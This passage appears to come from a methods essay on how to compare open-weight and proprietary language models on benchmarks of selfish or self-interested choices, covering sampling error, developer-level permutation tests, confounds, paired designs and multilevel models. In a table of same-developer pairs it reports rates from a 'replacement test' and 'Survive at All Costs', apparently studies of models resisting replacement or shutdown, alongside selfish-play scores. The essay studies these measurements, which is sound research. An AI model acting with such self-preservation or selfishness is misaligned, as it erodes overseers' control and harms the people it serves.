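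In twelve of the thirteen rows, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is smaller than the range within at least one of the two groups. The exception is Li and Shirado's public goods game, which compares two open-weight models with three proprietary ones. For the reasoning versions in the same game, the gap is 38 points, while the range among the proprietary models is 91 points. A narrow range from two or three models is weak evidence that they are similar, because adding models can widen the range but never narrow it.

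The thirteen rows in the table are also not independent results, because at least seven of them include the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Benchmark scores can support a claim about two models, two model families, or open-weight and proprietary models in general. Testing more scenarios makes the claim about the two models more certain but does little to strengthen the broader claims.

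For a single model, the standard error formula used earlier for SEBench gives the uncertainty. With the average strategic egoism rate of 68% and 880 scenarios, it is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 880) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

If the errors in two models' scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points. A difference of more than about 4.4 points is unlikely to be chance. The 50-point difference between Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 is well above that threshold, but the 2-point difference between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 could be chance.

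Both models answered the same scenarios, so a paired calculation can be more precise. If d is the share of scenarios in which only one of the two models chose selfishly, and g is the gap between their rates, then

standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

If Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed in 20% of the scenarios, the standard error of the gap between them would be 1.5 points, and the gap would still be too small to rule out chance.

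These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the scenarios are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 to write 80 scenarios for each workplace domain, drawing on at least about 20 roles, so there are up to about four scenarios per role. If answers about the same role have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.0 points.

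A claim about model families needs several models from each. On SEBench, all three Qwen models were more selfish than all three DeepSeek models. There are 20 ways to assign six models to two families of three, so random assignment would put the three most selfish models in the Qwen family one time in 20. Testing more scenarios would not change that figure. A claim about a family also usually covers its next model, but scores can vary considerably within a family. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than 20 points below both of the other DeepSeek models.

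*Machine individuality* separates the sources of variation in a way that explains why more scenarios help only the first claim. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses how language models rate words, using the equation

rating = overall average + word + model + word-and-model combination + noise

In SEBench, scenarios take the place of words. The scenario term covers how tempting a situation is to every model, the model term covers how selfish a model is in general, and the combination term covers how a particular model reacts to a particular situation. Repeating the same question reduces only the noise. Adding scenarios also averages out the scenario and combination terms. Averaging out the differences between models requires more models, and averaging out the differences between developers requires more developers.

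Suppose that developers' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, that models from the same developer have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average, and that scenario sampling adds an error of 1.6 points per model. The uncertainty of one group's average is then

standard error = √(10² / developers + 10² / models + 1.6² / models)

| Developers in the group | Models in the group | Scenarios | Standard error |
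|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 880 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 6 | 8,800 | 7.1 points |
| 6 | 12 | 880 | 5.0 points |

Using ten times as many scenarios does not change the result at this precision. The assumed 10-point spread between models is realistic because it matches the spread among DeepSeek models and among Qwen models on SEBench.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the variation between families directly. After they accounted for size, thinking and other factors, the standard deviation between families was 0.084 on their scale from 0 (best for everyone) to 1 (selfish). All their models have open weights, so openness contributes nothing to this figure. If someone randomly divided six such families into two groups of three, the gap would have a standard deviation of

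0.084 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.069

Gaps of up to about 0.13 would therefore be unremarkable, even with unlimited simulations. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.02 would take about 35 model families in each group.

### Counting developers instead of models

Models from one developer share training data, methods and staff, so three DeepSeek models are not three independent pieces of evidence about open weights. It is safer to compare developers than individual models. A permutation test assumes that openness is unrelated to selfishness, so the labels "open-weight" and "proprietary" could belong to any of the developers. It then counts how many ways of assigning the labels produce a gap in selfishness at least as large as the observed one.

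On SEBench, the developers' average rates of selfish choices are 88.6% for Google, 80.6% for Z.ai, 71.9% for Alibaba, 65.5% for Meta and 53.7% for DeepSeek. The number of ways to label two of the five as proprietary is

(5 × 4) / (2 × 1) = 10

Only the actual labelling puts the two highest-ranked developers in the proprietary group, so the p-value is 1/10. This set of developers can't give a smaller p-value, however large the gap between the groups. If the test treated the nine models as independent, there would be (9 × 8) / (2 × 1) = 36 ways to label two of them as proprietary, and the p-value would be 1/36. That would look significant at the usual 5% level only because the test counts related models separately.

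MoralSim has three developers on each side. The average morality scores are 63.8% for OpenAI, 55.8% for Anthropic, 48.7% for Meta, 30.1% for Google, 19.0% for DeepSeek and 7.9% for Alibaba. The number of labellings is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

Of the 20 possible labellings, the actual one gives the second-largest gap in favour of the proprietary group. Only swapping Google and Meta would give a larger gap, so the p-value is 2/20, or 1/10. SEBench and MoralSim therefore provide equally weak evidence for opposite conclusions.

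| Comparison | Developers, open / proprietary | Possible labellings | Labellings with at least this gap | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBench | 3 / 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| MoralSim | 3 / 3 | 20 | 2 | 1/20 |
| Public goods, no reasoning (Li and Shirado) | 2 / 3 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Tournament, cross-play | 4 / 3 | 35 | 12 | 1/35 |
| Ultimatum game (Araujo and Uhlig) | 4 / 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
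| Dictator game (Polachek and colleagues) | 1 / 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |

These p-values are one-sided, so they cover only gaps in the observed direction. A researcher who had not predicted that direction in advance should roughly double them. With four open-weight and four proprietary developers, there are (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 ways to assign the labels, so a complete separation would give a p-value of 1/70. Einwiller and colleagues' dictator game had four developers in each group, and its results did not divide by openness.

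A regression can give a very small p-value even when the models come from only a few developers. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested 35 older models on tasks from psychology, including one in which the player inflates an imaginary balloon for a growing reward that is lost if it bursts. They concluded that open-weight models took fewer risks, with a p-value below 0.001. But 24 of the 29 open-weight models were versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, and the other five came from two other original developers. The six proprietary models also came from three developers. With three developers in each group, a permutation test that treated each developer as one unit could not give a p-value below 1/20. The regression groups some fine-tuned versions with their originals, but this does not increase the number of developers.

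*GlossoGen* (2026) tests how well a newly arrived model uses a language that other models have developed. It reports that an open-weight learner benefits less than a proprietary one from seeing more history (p = 0.042). The open-weight learner was always Llama 3.3 70B, while the proprietary learners were two Claude models and GPT-5.4, so the p-value is evidence only about Llama compared with those three models. A claim about open weights in general would require comparing developers, and with one open-weight developer and two proprietary ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

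Some developers build on other developers' models, which further reduces the amount of independent evidence. InternVL3.5-GPT-OSS, which de Melo and colleagues tested, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory but uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as its language model. DeepSeek's distilled model in the ultimatum game started as a Qwen model.

### How the confounds work

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so if open-weight models make more self-interested choices than proprietary ones, something else must explain the difference. A developer might train a model differently because it plans to publish the weights, or a company might add something when it turns a model into a service. The two groups may also differ for reasons unrelated to publication.

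Differences in model size complicate the comparison. Larger models can calculate payoffs and follow long rules better, which may make them more cooperative in one game and more selfish in another. Developers publish the sizes of open-weight models but usually not of proprietary ones, so a regression that adjusts for size has to rely on guesses. Coda-Forno and colleagues list 70 billion parameters for the largest open-weight model and 100 billion for the smallest proprietary one. Comparing the two groups at equal size therefore depends entirely on assuming that the effect of size continues in a straight line beyond each group's observed range. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that missing information about proprietary models may have made their analysis less precise.

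Release date matters because developers change their data and methods between generations. In the tournament, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time and Google's became more so, so a comparison of the two depends on which years the researcher samples. Date can also affect how much models differ from one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked many models to estimate that risk and found that newer models gave more similar answers. The precision of the distribution, a measure of how closely the answers cluster, grew by a factor of 2.43 with each later year of release. Nobody has shown that selfish choices converge in the same way. If they do, more models of the same age would add less new information than their number suggests.

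Whether a model reasons can depend on its settings as well as its weights. Backmann and colleagues turned thinking off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to save money, so only one of the five proprietary models in MoralSim ran as a reasoning model, compared with two of the four open-weight models. With Gemini counted as a non-reasoning model, the open-weight models score 22 points lower than the proprietary ones among non-reasoning models and 35 points lower among reasoning models. The uneven mix of reasoning and non-reasoning models accounts for only about 3 to 7 points of the 32-point gap between the groups.

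Post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond to users, can reverse a behaviour without changing the model's size or original training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version, both open-weight, performed equally well in the balloon task but took opposite approaches to risk. Either group's average therefore depends on the post-training methods its developers used, and one developer with a strict approach can make its group look less selfish.

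Hidden instructions and filters act after training. Coda-Forno and colleagues expected hidden instructions to make proprietary models more cautious, but the proprietary models took more risks. That result doesn't rule out such an effect, because the "open-source" label in their regression also covers every other engineering difference between the groups. Filters can change a score by removing answers. If a service blocks the most selfish replies and the benchmark leaves out missing answers, the model will look less selfish than it would without the filter. Leaving cautious refusals out of the count would make it look more selfish.

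Studies may also access open-weight and proprietary models through different services. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* ran all five open-weight models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to companies that host models, and ran the Claude and OpenAI models through their developers' own services. Hosts can compress the same weights to different degrees, format prompts differently or limit the length of an answer, and OpenRouter's name alone doesn't identify the host. Four Gemini models in the cross-play test also ran through OpenRouter. They cooperated 30% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the seven proprietary models that ran directly. This is some evidence that the choice of service had no large effect, although the developers also differ. A proper check would run the same weights on several hosts.

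Affonso gave the frontier models a smaller test to save money. At the reported price of about $0.153 per trial, running Claude Opus 4.6 for as many trials as Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $580, so Affonso could have run the full test on a few frontier models for a moderate sum.

A developer may train a model on another model's answers, and the new model can then pick up the other's generosity, caution or tendency to treat a game as a textbook exercise. If open-weight developers train on proprietary models' answers, the two groups will become more alike, and a comparison will underestimate any effect of the developers' own methods. Several open-weight models trained on the same source may also share a tendency that comes from that source but can be mistaken for an effect of publishing the weights.

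### Pairs from one developer

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. The published results already contain a few such pairs from OpenAI and Google:

| Developer and test | Open-weight | Proprietary | More selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, replacement test | GPT-OSS, two models: 53.2% | GPT-5, five models: 37.6% | Open-weight |
| OpenAI, *Survive at All Costs* | GPT-OSS-20B: 2% | GPT-5-Chat, inner thoughts: 93% | Proprietary |
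| Google, MemeEconomy, low pressure | Gemma 3, two models: 76% | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro: 28% | Open-weight |
| Google, DECIDE-SIM, scarce power | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8 uses | Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Flash 8B: 18.5 uses | Proprietary |

For both developers, the direction of the difference between open-weight and proprietary models depends on the test, but the pairs are not well matched. In the replacement test, the GPT-5 models' rates range from 20% to 61%, and both GPT-OSS rates fall within that range. Changing only the reasoning effort changed GPT-OSS-20B's rate by 32 points. Gemma 3 is also a generation older than the Gemini models in MemeEconomy. De Melo and colleagues tested Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, which are closer in date, on the prisoner's dilemma, but they did not analyse them as a pair and show the Gemma results only in a chart.

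A better study would choose one open-weight and one proprietary model from each developer, as close as possible in release date, size and reasoning setting. At least six developers have released both kinds: Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Meta. If openness made no difference, either model in a pair would be equally likely to be the more selfish one, so the chance that the open-weight model would be more selfish in all six is

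(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

A study that compares open-weight and proprietary models from the same developer needs fewer models than one that compares unrelated developers, because each developer serves as its own control. With five such pairs, if neither type were more prone to self-interested choices, the probability that the open-weight model would make more of them in every pair would be 1/32. The paired models can still differ in other ways, because developers choose which models' weights to publish and may keep their largest or newest ones private.

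### The same weights with and without the service

An open-weight model allows a more direct experiment on what a service adds. A researcher can run the downloaded weights with no system prompt, run them again with the prompt used in a product, and then send the same questions to the hosted product. The difference between the first two runs measures the effect of the prompt, and the difference between the second run and the hosted product measures the effect of everything else the host has changed, such as filters and compression. Einwiller and colleagues did the first part of this experiment with the dictator game when they moved companies' system prompts between models.

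More scenarios are useful here because the claim concerns one set of weights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the 5% level, the paired formula gives

number of scenarios = (d − g²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

If the two versions disagree in 15% of scenarios and the true gap is 5 points, detecting the gap takes about 460 scenarios, so SEBench's 880 would be enough.

Downloaded weights also make a result easier to repeat. A second team can run the same model years later, compare it with a compressed copy or change the internal activity associated with generosity. De Melo and colleagues chose to study open-weight models for their transparency and reproducibility, and because companies increasingly run them on their own machines. Cost can complicate replication with proprietary models. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times in each condition, five times with maximum thinking and five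 times with a high but cheaper setting. The maximum-thinking runs cost $1,980 and the others cost $270. The published average combines these two versions of the test.

### A model with several levels

When perfect matches are unavailable, a multilevel regression can adjust for several differences at once. If p is the probability that a model makes the selfish choice in a scenario, a suitable equation is

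ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × open + c₁ × log₁₀(size) + c₂ × release date + c₃ × reasoning + developer + model + scenario

"Open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a proprietary one, so b estimates the difference between the groups when size, date and reasoning are equal. The left side converts a probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which the gap between SEBench's group averages of 63% and 85% is about 1.2. The last three terms allow each developer, model and scenario to differ from the average.

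Like the regression by Kumar and colleagues, this one pulls uncertain estimates of these three terms towards zero. Using the standard deviations of 10 points assumed earlier, and ignoring scenario error, it would multiply a developer's raw difference from the average by

10² / (10² + 10² / number of models)

A developer that seems 20 points more selfish than average would get an estimate of 10 points if it had one model and 15 if it had three, because estimates based on fewer models are pulled closer to the average. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models' performance in 54 languages, uses this approach because separate estimates for hundreds of model-language combinations would be unstable. It also leaves out a term for combinations with only one observation each, because that term couldn't be distinguished from noise. Similarly, when a developer has only one model, the data can't show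 whether an unusual score reflects the developer or that model.

No equation can compensate for having too few developers. SEBench has five, and the equation has five coefficients (a, b, c₁, c₂ and c₃) even before its last three terms. If every developer has only open-weight or only proprietary models, b also depends entirely on comparisons between developers. Including developers with both kinds of model would let the regression estimate b within each of them, and even let b differ between them.

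None of the thirteen comparisons uses a design like this. Kumar and colleagues fitted a multilevel model of selfish play but included no proprietary models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* is the closest analysis that covers both kinds. Its predictors are whether a model's weights are open, the developer's region, release date, price, context length and reasoning level. Price is a rough substitute for unpublished size, though it also reflects profit margins and discounts. The study estimates the effect of reasoning by comparing each of 168 models with itself at two or more reasoning levels. It also calculates some of its uncertainty estimates by resampling whole models instead of individual answers. A study of selfish choices could adopt all these methods, preferably resampling developers as well.

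### What a buyer needs to know

A company choosing a model may not care why it behaves as it does. If a proprietary service makes selfish choices because of a hidden instruction, the customer still gets those choices. For a buyer comparing two named services, such confounds are part of the product, so a test that removed them would not measure what the buyer would get.

This is a good defence of comparing particular models, but it doesn't justify choosing by group. A buyer purchases one model, not the average of all open-weight or proprietary ones. Suppose the buyer picks one model of each kind at random from a benchmark:

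| Benchmark | Possible pairs | Pairs in which the open-weight model was less selfish |
|---|---|---|
| SEBench, 2026 | 14 | 14 |
| MoralSim | 20 | 2 |
| Tournament, cross-play | 55 | 31 |

A buyer who learned from SEBench to prefer open-weight models would usually choose the more selfish model on MoralSim. In the tournament, following that rule would work little better than chance. Individual models' scores are more useful if the benchmark resembles the intended job. A company choosing a model to negotiate for it should test how the model treats a client's money, since several models that gave away their own money kept nearly all of a client's.

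The buyer also needs to test the whole system as it will run, with the same host, system prompt, reasoning setting and model version. A descriptive comparison works well for this, because the buyer can use it to identify a model that behaves much worse than its alternatives or to detect when an update has changed behaviour. A government deciding whether to restrict the publication of weights, however, needs to know what would change if a developer kept the same model private, which it can't learn from a ranking of existing products.
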